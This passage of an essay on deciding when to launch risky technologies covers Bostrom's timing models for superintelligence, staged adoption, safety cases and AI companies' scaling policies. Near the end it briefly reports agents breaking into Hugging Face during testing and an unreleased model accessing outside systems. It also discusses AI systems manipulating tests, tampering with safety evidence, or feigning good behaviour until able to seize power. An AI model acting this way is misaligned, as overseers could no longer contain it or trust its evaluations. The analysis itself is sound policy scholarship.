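Pettigrew finds that the result survives large changes in the probability of extinction. It is less secure if the happy future is worth more than the pleasure in it, for example because of its art and science. With an exponent of 1.5, the answer reverses if that future is about three times as valuable. The result also comes largely from his assumption that a long, happy future is a one-in-100,000 chance, because raising a very small probability to a power shrinks it enormously. Suppose instead that the happy future has a 10 percent chance and the miserable future 0.1 percent, which keeps the odds between them at 100 to one. The happy future then has about 20 times the weight of the miserable one, and the cautious donor should prevent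 extinction. She would need an exponent above 3 to prefer the Quiet End Foundation, which is more caution than Buchak considers reasonable, whereas just over 1.4 is enough with Pettigrew's figures.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that hastening extinction is a poor way to avoid a miserable future, even for someone who wants above all to avoid one. She could work against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming instead. If two projects reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that replaces it with a good future is better than the one that replaces it with extinction, however cautious she is. The Quiet End Foundation is also unrealistic, because voluntary extinction would require everyone on Earth to stop having children, and other routes, such as biological weapons or reckless AI development, could easily leave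 survivors in a worse world. This reply seems decisive against acting on the argument, but it doesn't remove the theoretical problem, because Pettigrew can still ask what a cautious donor should do if those were her only options.

They also explain the hikers case differently. The leader should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent, and this explanation doesn't require a special rule about attitudes to risk. Consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how cautious he is.

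Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, raises a deeper difficulty for applying a risk weighting to the total, as Pettigrew does. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have Allais's preferences. One policy gives Afryea a certain $1 million and Beom-seok a 10 percent chance of $5 million. The other gives Afryea the gamble she would reject and Beom-seok an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Both prefer the first policy. But the lottery is arranged so that, whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay out the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. Anyone who applies a risk weighting to the total will therefore be indifferent between them. Respecting the two people's attitudes requires working out how good each policy is for each person before combining the results.

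That order of calculation is impossible for most of the people in Pettigrew's futures. Someone who might never be born has no level of well-being in the futures without her, so we can't calculate how good the gamble is for her. Pettigrew answered an earlier draft by saying that we have to justify to other people only the attitude to risk we adopt, not the final choice. Mogensen replies that someone who chose the policy both people disliked could offer the same defence, and it would satisfy neither of them. If he is right, respect for future people can't require us to be cautious on their behalf, though a person may still be cautious on her own behalf.

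Risk weighting can also penalise a useful new ability. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that will either both become utopias, worth 100 each, or both become dystopias, worth −100 each. The chance of utopia is 70 percent, and an empty planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a cautious planner would prefer an empty planet. Humanity could die out now and leave the other planet's future to chance. Or it could wait and die out later, with an even chance of first gaining the power to prevent civilisation on the other planet. By the planner's own formula, dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might remove a gamble she considers bad. Waiting scores lower because the added possibility that both planets end up empty takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

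## Irreversibility and how long to wait

For anyone who goes by expected value, having the option to decide later never makes things worse, as long as keeping it requires no sacrifice and nobody has to use it. Waiting usually has drawbacks, though. If a technology might cure ageing, people die during the delay whom it could have saved. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what people would learn or repair in the meantime.

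### The value of finding out first

Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it proves safe and −500 if it proves harmful, and the chance of harm is 10 percent. Launching it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Never launching is worth 0. Launching has the higher expected value whenever the chance of harm is below one in six, so a 10 percent risk looks acceptable.

But suppose a government can study the technology for five years first, losing 10 units of the benefit, and will know by the end whether it is harmful. The government then launches the technology and gets 90 if it is safe, or drops it and gets 0 if it is harmful. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, about twice as much as launching now. If the study reveals nothing, launching after five years carries the same risk for a smaller benefit and is worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31.

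Waiting can make sense even if the study might fail. If the study reveals the truth with probability s, waiting is worth 31 + 50 × s, which is more than 40 when s is above 18 percent.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out this idea of option value in 1974. Someone who looks only at the average outcome of launching will go ahead because 40 is more than 0, giving up the chance to cancel without noticing its value.

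Waiting is worthwhile only if the harm is hard to reverse and someone will act on the study's findings. If the government could withdraw the technology after a year, with total damage of only 20, launching now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, which is better than waiting. People would lose less by learning about the harm through use than by delaying the launch to study it. A company that will launch whatever the study shows gets only 31 from waiting, however good the study is.

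Delay can also be irreversible. A woman who dies in the third year of a study can't benefit from a technology launched in the fifth year. Waiting keeps the option open for humanity but not for her, so the advice to keep options open isn't enough to decide how long to wait.

### When the risk is low enough

A technology can become safer over time as well as better understood. Bostrom models this for superintelligence by letting p, the risk that a launch kills everyone, fall at a rate r as safety work proceeds. As in his comparison of launching now with never launching, m₀ is the yearly chance of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the much lower yearly chance after a successful launch.

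Suppose people put off the launch by a very short time, Δ years. The risk falls by r × p × Δ. A safe launch gives each person 1/m₁ further years on average, so they gain r × p × Δ/m₁ expected years. They also live through the delay itself, which adds Δ. But a fraction m₀ × Δ of them die before the launch, and each of those loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years it offered. Delay is worthwhile as long as:

r × p/m₁ + 1 > m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁

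Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is already lower than that, it is best to launch at once.

With Bostrom's values of 1/40 for m₀ and 1/1,400 for m₁, and a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year (r of about 0.22), the best time to launch is after about seven years, when the risk is about 10 percent. In the first year, waiting lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, and the deaths of people who don't live until the launch offset a little over one point of that gain. By the seventh year, the gain and the offset are each about two points. Expected remaining life is 1,059 years with this delay, compared with 700 years with an immediate launch.

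For the impersonal view, Bostrom cites an earlier model by Binder that weighs the risk of a launch against the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, and a safe launch removes a background hazard of m a year, the same reasoning gives:

p* = m/(m + r)

If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about 21 years, when the launch carries a risk of about 0.45 percent. Over those years, the risk from other causes adds up to 2 percent, more than four times the risk of the launch.

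The rate of safety progress matters a great deal on both views. The table applies the two rules to an initial risk of 50 percent:

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait, for people now alive | Risk at launch | Wait, for humanity's survival | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 64 years | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 21 years | 0.45% |
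| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years | 0.14% |

For people now alive, the longest waits come when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If it is very slow, most of them die before it achieves much, and if it is very fast, it is soon done. With no progress, the rule reduces to Bostrom's 97 percent limit. Haggstrom points to cases in which immediate launch is best even at a 95 percent risk. In Bostrom's basic model, this happens only when safety work achieves nothing. If the risk falls by even 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 17 years.

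One entry in Bostrom's table of waiting times appears to be a slip. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the table lists 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

A compromise between the two views is also easier than it appears from the table. Suppose the risk falls by 20 percent a year and people would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of later generations. They could then wait 15 years instead of seven, and the risk at launch would be 1.7 percent instead of 10. People now alive lose fairly little by waiting a few years past the best date, because the remaining risk keeps falling.

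### Impatience and better lives

Bostrom then adds several complications, whose effects partly cancel out. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the basic wait is 9.4 years.

If people discount future years at 3 percent a year, the wait rises to 11.3 years. A successful launch is then worth about 33 discounted years instead of 1,400, and never launching is worth 18, so there is much less reason to hurry. Discounting has far more effect when safety work is slow. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

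If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, it would be best to wait about three and a half years, until the risk had fallen to 34 percent. A better future makes it worse to die before the launch, but it also makes a failed launch worse, so in the limit the best time to launch is whenever people have the greatest chance of reaching that future.

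If the technology would make life much better, discounting can also become a reason to act sooner instead of a reason to wait. Impatient people care less about extra centuries of life, which favors waiting, but they also want the better life to start soon.

Finally, Bostrom applies his mild curvature, so each additional year counts for less as life gets longer. This raises the wait to 8.4 years, with a risk at launch of 21 percent. The curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the first days of further life get enormous weight, and in two cases the best wait is three or four days. Those results are not worth taking seriously, but the effect on longer waits is reasonable. Someone who values the next ten years more than any later ten will want to secure some of them before risking a launch.

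### Fast development, then a pause

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to fall in bursts, with the largest just after someone has built an AGI but before they deploy it. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the AGI exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its own abilities to speed up the work. Progress then slows as they run out of easy problems.

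In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, at 25 percent for a year, at 5 percent for five years, and at 2 percent after that. An initial risk of 50 percent would be about 35 percent after the first phase, 26 percent after the second and 20 percent after the third. These are the best pauses, with the discounting, better lives and curvature all included:

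| Risk when AGI becomes available | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose how quickly to reach AGI. Suppose it would normally take five years, during which the risk would start at 50 percent and fall by a twentieth each year. The best plan is then to build the system at once, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works better than waiting to build because the first 1.3 years of work with the finished system remove nearly half the risk, far more than the same time spent on weaker systems.

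The best length of pause depends on the background death rate. If medicine cut everyone's mortality to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause at a 50 percent risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 at a discount rate of 1.5 percent. If weaker AI systems made the world dangerous enough to double the death rate, the best pause at a 20 percent risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall around that time, since new medicines need long trials before they can save many people. He explores a breakthrough against ageing as a separate scenario but doesn't estimate its probability, so his main results don't include it.

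A short pause is best here only if we count just the people now alive. On the impersonal rule, with the same phases and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a 50 percent risk would justify a pause of about 78 years. Humanity would then have an 88 percent chance of surviving, compared with 74 percent if it launched after 1.3 years.

### Letting tests decide

In these models the decision-maker knows the risk and only has to wait for it to fall. In Bostrom's last model the decision-maker doesn't know the risk, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent when the AGI first exists. Developers test the AGI each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

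In the scenario where AGI is available immediately, the first test comes after about ten weeks. By then safety work has reduced the average risk from 50 percent to 40. If the system passes, the developers should lower their estimate to 24 percent, and if it fails, they should raise it to 64. After each test they can launch or continue working.

The best policy in that scenario is to wait about 1.4 years on average if the system started at a 1 percent risk and nearly nine years if it started at 99 percent. Without tests, everyone would have to wait 3.9 years. Testing reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent and delays the average launch by about a year. In another scenario, tests bring the launch forward by two years and raise the risk at launch slightly, because developers no longer have to delay a safe system just in case it is dangerous.

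The measured benefit is small, between 0.06 and 3.6 percent of expected utility across eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and fairly insensitive, so they can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. On the other hand, the model treats each test as an independent draw. If a dangerous system behaves well whenever it is tested, passing ten tests may be hardly better evidence of safety than passing one.

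### Doubts about the numbers

The most serious technical problem is the death rate. Bostrom derives an annual rate of 1 in 40 from people's average remaining life. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, instead of the actual 62 million. Most people are far from old age, so few will die in the next decade and many more will die later. A constant rate spreads those later deaths evenly over time, which makes a short wait look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

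The launch rule still holds if m₀ is the actual death rate at the time. With 62 million deaths a year, a 50 percent risk that falls by a fifth each year should drop to about 3 percent before launch, which takes about 12 years. Bostrom's figure gives a threshold of 10 percent, reached after seven years. The threshold would be slightly higher in practice because the death rate of people now alive rises as they age.

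The rates of safety progress are assumptions too, and Bostrom calls some of them perhaps unrealistically extreme. In the scenario above, every pause he recommends ends exactly when a slower phase begins. The 1.3 years is the combined length of the two fast phases he assumed. If those phases lasted three years, the best pause might well be three years. His argument that researchers will learn a lot from the finished system is plausible, but it doesn't establish how long that learning will take.

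Not knowing how fast safety work will reduce the risk is a reason for a short wait. Suppose the risk is 50 percent, and safety work is equally likely to reduce it by a fifth each year or to achieve nothing. On Bostrom's figures, launching now gives 700 expected years of life. Suppose also that people can tell after one year whether safety work is reducing the risk. If it isn't, they launch then, which gives 684 expected years. If it is, they wait for the best launch date, which gives 1,059. The average is 871. Compared with launching now, this plan loses 16 expected years if safety work achieves nothing and gains 359 if it reduces the risk.

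The rate at which risk falls can also change. Raising it from 10 percent a year to 20 percent shortens the best wait for people now alive from 9.4 years to 7.3 and halves the risk at launch. More money for safety research might raise the rate, but a pause that also stopped safety research would not.

Bostrom also assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. Suppose keeping a dangerous system in the laboratory carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year until it is successfully launched. If launch risk falls by 20 percent a year, the best wait on the impersonal view then drops from 21 years to about eight. The laboratory risk could also be a reason to do more of the waiting before anyone builds the system, contrary to Bostrom's advice.

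### Who sets the date?

Under the launch rule, the best date for each person depends on how long they have left to live. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year, a woman with five years left would want to launch after about three months, at a risk of 47 percent. Her granddaughter, with 60 years left, would want to wait nine years, until the risk was below 7 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He acknowledges that many grandmothers would accept a later date for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks younger people's concern for their parents roughly balances this.

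A government that sees a 5 percent chance each year of being destroyed by a rival, and cares only about its own survival, would launch after four and a half years at a risk of 18 percent. Humanity as a whole faces a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, so for humanity that launch would come about 17 years too early.

There is also a risk of endless postponement. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water for another minute. The people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, and each new group may prefer to leave the launch to the next. The rule avoids this by setting a level of risk rather than a number of years, because safety work eventually lowers the risk to that level. But it works only if each group keeps to the same level.

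Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause depends heavily on being able to pause. Take his example in which AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work goes through the same phases. Counting plain years of life at his death rate, these are the expected years per person:

| | With a 1.3-year pause | With no pause |
|---|---|---|
| Build AGI at once | 1,002 | 700 |
| Build it in five years | 960 | 762 |

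Hurrying gains 42 years if the pause is certain, but losing the pause afterwards would lose 302. If the slower route guaranteed a pause, hurrying would be better only if it left at least an 86 percent chance of one. With the actual death rate, the slower route is better even if both allow the pause, at about 1,070 years compared with 1,025. Hurrying would be narrowly better again with a 3 percent discount rate and a life twice as good after launch.

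A race makes the pause less likely, because a developer that stops can lose its lead. Bostrom likes the idea of a front-runner using its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead today is a few months at most. With three and a half months, a developer could finish the first phase of the work but not the second, and would launch at a risk of about 35 percent instead of 26 percent.

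## Staged development and its tests

A five-year study helps only if researchers can discover the harm before anyone uses the technology. Often they can't, so a government may do better to let a few people use it first. The technology in the earlier example was worth 100 if safe and −500 if harmful, with a 10 percent chance of harm. Launching it immediately had an expected value of 40, compared with 81 for studying it for five years.

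Suppose the government instead allows the technology at 5 percent of full scale for those five years. If it is safe, the trial recovers 0.5 of the 10 units lost to delay, so the plan is worth 90.5. If it is harmful, and harm rises in proportion to use, the trial does 5 percent of the full-scale damage, or 25 units, and the government then withdraws the technology. The plan's expected value is 0.9 × 90.5 − 0.1 × 25, or about 79, which is nearly as good as the study and almost twice as good as launching at once.

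A trial can also make a technology worth pursuing when society would otherwise have to reject it. With a 30 percent chance of harm, launching at once has an expected value of −80, compared with about 56 for running the trial first.

Some harms don't grow in proportion to use, though. A drug that injures one patient in a hundred injures fewer people when fewer take it, but an engineered organism that spreads by itself may do as much damage from one field as from a thousand. If any use triggers the full harm, the trial in the original example is worth 0.9 × 90.5 − 0.1 × 500, or about 31. This is less than the value of launching at once, because the trial carries the whole risk and delays most of the benefit. With a 30 percent chance of harm, the trial would be worth about −87, and refusing would be best.

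The trial is also worth only 31 if it reveals nothing, or if it reveals the harm and nobody withdraws the technology. So small steps are best when the early ones are much safer than the last but still show whether the last is dangerous.

### Adopting one sector at a time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this idea to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, sectors that have switched should go back, but some can't. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of ChatGPT even after learning that it harms their students.

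Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Belief in the disaster falls for as long as none occurs:

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent, double a median estimate of about 10 percent from an AI Impacts survey on existential risk, because they also want to cover lesser disasters. They set λ at 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes an average of 20 years to arrive.

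A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − 1) × N/(ρ − gₙ)]

N and O are the sector's yearly outputs with the new and old technology, and these grow at rates gₙ and gₒ. The discount rate is ρ, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. After a disaster, using the new technology does yearly damage of d times N. The right side multiplies the yearly chance of a disaster after which the sector can't switch back by the resulting loss. That loss is all future output from the old technology plus all future damage in excess of what the new one produces.

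In the paper's numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, and half the sectors that have switched can't go back. Damage ranges from one to five times output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, then after 30 years without a disaster, switching raises a sector's output by about 20 percent. A sector where damage would be twice output has an expected loss of about 18 percent, so it should switch. A sector where damage would be three times output has an expected loss of 29 percent, so it should wait about five more years.

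Applying the rule to all sectors gives these results for the two growth rates in the paper:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

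Adoption starts slowly and accelerates once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Surprisingly, the better technology takes longer to spread. Its adoption starts after about nine years instead of 18, because it pulls ahead of the old technology sooner, but it reaches the last sector about 16 years later.

Damage from a disaster grows along with the technology. At a 4 percent discount rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value about 71 times the first year's damage. At 3.8 percent growth, the multiple is 500. Growth also raises the present value of future benefits, but a short delay loses only a small part of them, while a disaster can prevent a sector from ever recovering.

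The paradox depends on the assumption that damage grows as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that if damage stays fixed, faster growth leads to faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker at both growth rates. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They think growing damage fits AI better, since more capable systems can do more harm when people misuse them. That is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for damage that people learn to repair. The figure of 500 is based on the assumption that people never learn to repair the damage.

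I have more doubts about how the belief in a disaster falls with each year that passes without one. In the model, the yearly chance of disaster is the same however powerful the technology has become, so twenty quiet years with weak AI count fully as evidence about the much stronger AI that follows. A government that used the model to plan for superintelligence would become more confident each year without having tested anything like the system it feared.

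Markets adopt too fast in this model because firms ignore some of the damage they do to others. In one illustration, each firm counts only the square root of the social damage, so a firm whose technology would do damage worth four times its output acts as if the damage were only twice its output. In the paper's calculations, the last sector then adopts the technology after about 30 years instead of 43, or about 40 instead of 59 if the technology grows faster.

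A government could correct this with a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore, but it would need to know a great deal about every sector. A single tax on all sectors is simpler and slows adoption, but it can't change which sectors adopt first. If AI-made disinformation is profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy, those companies will still adopt AI early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a *regulatory sandbox* for such cases, in which the government lets safer sectors use the technology freely and bars the most dangerous ones from using it until a set date.

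### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and asks what happens if people can learn only by using the technology.

His model has two periods. Using AI at full scale for one period brings a benefit b, and does damage d if it is harmful, with d larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the fraction of full scale at which people use it. Suppose the chance of harm is 20 percent. If people use AI at half scale and see no harm, that chance falls to 11 percent. If they don't use AI, the chance stays at 20 percent.

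When people can stop using AI without lasting damage, the best choice is either full use or none. Full use is best if the chance of harm is below:

(1 + v) × b/(d + v × b)

Here v is the weight of the second period relative to the first. With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and v = 0.9, the limit on the chance of harm is 39 percent, compared with 25 percent without learning. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but the knowledge gained is worth 0.63 because people will continue only if AI proves safe.

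When people can't stop using AI, partial use can be best. With the same numbers, they should use it fully if the chance of harm is below about 15 percent. They should start at 69 percent of full scale if the chance is 20 percent, and at 42 percent if it is 28 percent. Above about 29 percent, they shouldn't start at all. Optimists should therefore go more slowly than they would if they couldn't learn, while moderate pessimists should start using AI when they would otherwise refuse. These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 manuscript, in which two printed formulas seem to contain algebra errors.

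Gans's assumption makes small trials less valuable. If a trial at 5 percent scale has only a 5 percent chance of revealing the harm, the trial in the earlier example is worth 34 instead of 79, and launching at once is better. The best trial would run at about 59 percent of full scale and be worth 48.

But small trials are often much more informative than the proportional rule implies. If a drug injures one patient in a hundred, doctors will probably notice after treating a few thousand people, even if millions will eventually take it. The rule fits rare failures better. If something goes wrong once in a million uses, a trial with 50,000 uses has about a 5 percent chance of showing it. In a newspaper column, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That is good advice when an experiment can reveal the harm before it becomes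 hard to limit.

His model also suits the harms he is mainly concerned with, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, better than it suits extinction. People can observe those harms and respond to them. Extinction would leave no second period in which to use what people had learned, so lab learning, however imperfect, is the only kind that can help with that danger.

A series of steps may be irreversible even when each step seems reversible. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of nuclear reactors. Some early designs probably had better safety prospects than the light-water reactor, but the American navy chose light water for its submarines, and private companies then built on that work. By the time safety fears halted new construction, the alternative designs were far less developed. A government that wants to be able to withdraw a technology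 may therefore have to keep developing a substitute.

### What a gate needs

Staged development depends on the decisions between stages, which engineers often call gates. A gate needs a measurable result, a limit set before the measurement, and a person or body able to refuse permission to continue. Without a limit set in advance, people who have spent years on a project can decide that almost any result is good enough.

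In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a simple process with two gates. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must test it in a sandbox. After the test, the regulator decides whether to release the system or withdraw it. They argue that taxes alone wouldn't work, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each developer expects.

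A test result rarely settles whether a new system is safe, so someone has to explain what the result implies. In many safety-critical industries, the developer does this in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that a chatbot is safe for answering customers' questions gives little reason to think it is safe with access to a company's servers.

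A safety case requires the developer to state the assumptions that connect a trial to the full launch, so that critics can challenge them. But like the safety arguments for particle colliders, a safety case can't by itself show that a risk is far smaller than the chance that the case contains a serious mistake.

Developers could be required to make a safety case before they train a system, as well as before they release it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a safety case required only before release would have come too late. But a safety case made before training has to rely on predictions about a system that doesn't yet exist, so developers would need to show that their containment would hold even if those predictions were wrong.

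### How much risk to allow

Nuclear regulators set numerical goals for risk. In 1986 the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the goal allows an added risk of about one in two million a year. Nobody can measure such a small risk by counting deaths, so regulators also set targets for the reactor itself, such as a chance of severe core damage below about one in 10,000 a year. Engineers estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators.

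A limit of one in two million a year would be extremely strict for AI. A 10 percent risk of extinction spread evenly over a century is about one in 950 a year, roughly 2,000 times as high. Ord and colleagues considered a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for colliders. Applied to a single AI launch, that limit would be stricter still, because with today's population it allows only a one in eight million chance of extinction.

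The nuclear limit may not be right for a technology that might cure ageing. Other power stations can supply the same electricity, so people give up little by demanding very safe reactors. For superintelligence, if the risk fell by a fifth each year, the earlier launch rules allowed a 10 percent risk when the priority was people now alive, but only 0.45 percent when it was humanity's survival. A regulator who sets a single limit is therefore favouring one of these priorities over the other.

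A limit on probability is also hard to enforce when experts' estimates differ so widely. AI companies therefore mostly use *capability thresholds*, which require more protection once a system can do something dangerous, such as help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Testing what a system can do is easier than estimating the chance that it will end civilisation. But a capability threshold does not specify how much risk is acceptable after the protections are in place.

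### The companies' own gates

AI companies began writing such thresholds into their policies in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve policies of this kind. Many rely on *if-then commitments*, which are promises to take a particular precaution if a system reaches a particular level of ability.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy was a strong example of staged development. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if its safeguards weren't ready before a system reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

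Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be less safe. The worry is reasonable, but every company in a race, including the least careful, can make the same argument.

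The policy still contains gates. One applies when AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when AI progress doubles in speed (two years' usual progress in one year) and automation is a plausible cause. These triggers are at least partly measurable. At this threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, among other things, even hostile states couldn't use or steal the system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and says third parties should ideally judge these arguments for the whole industry.

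For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors' systems are dangerous anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it. The policy requires an outside review when a system has passed the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and cannot veto the decision, so their comments may arrive after it is made.

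Anthropic does commit to delay if it has such a system and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case for safety or no longer had a significant lead. If Bostrom is right that any lead today is a few months at most, this commitment guarantees little delay. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

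In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach and published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. The new document covers systems used inside the company only in some cases, such as when they might get around human oversight. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test.

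A company can revise its own limits for good reasons or because they have become inconvenient. Some laws now build on these policies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asks Congress for mandatory safety rules tied to what AI systems can do. A legal threshold would also bind competitors, removing the main reason Anthropic gives for not promising to stop on its own.

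### Dangers that appear only at full scale

Even strict gates can let a dangerous technology through if the danger appears only after the last gate. Smaller steps can help with some of these dangers. Going from 5 percent to full scale in one step is a 20-fold increase. A government that at most doubles the scale each time needs five steps, but it never goes far beyond what it has already observed. This works if the harm grows steadily, because a larger trial then gives some warning, but it works badly if nothing happens until use passes a critical level.

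Small tests can miss effects that come from interactions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, which a test with a single agent couldn't have shown. People also change their behaviour as a technology spreads. Gans points out that a social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. In schools, a brief trial of generative AI might show students losing motivation but miss later gains from personal tutoring. Small tests can therefore make a technology look either better or worse than it is.

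Testing AI has the added problem that the system may respond to the test itself. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and that an advanced system might do much of the research its developers use to judge its safety. It therefore recommends that developers consider whether the system has tampered with their evidence.

A system that aimed to seize power would have little reason to try while people could easily stop it. It might behave well in every small trial and become dangerous only when it had enough access to succeed. Before the last step, its developers would therefore need something besides good trial results, such as a way to inspect its aims directly or safeguards that would work even if those aims were bad.

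## Who may take a risk on everyone's behalf

A launch can pass every test and have a good expected value even though the people it endangers never agreed to it. In medicine, lack of consent would be enough to stop a procedure. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds.

### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with the two people closest to her. A canal bridge has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman had asked almost none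 of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

Häggström mentions two more differences. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from an AI model, and both the benefits and the possible losses are vastly greater than in the taxi case. He thinks these differences also strengthen Altman's duty to hold back. His point about the stakes is doubtful, since larger benefits could justify a risk that saving five minutes couldn't.

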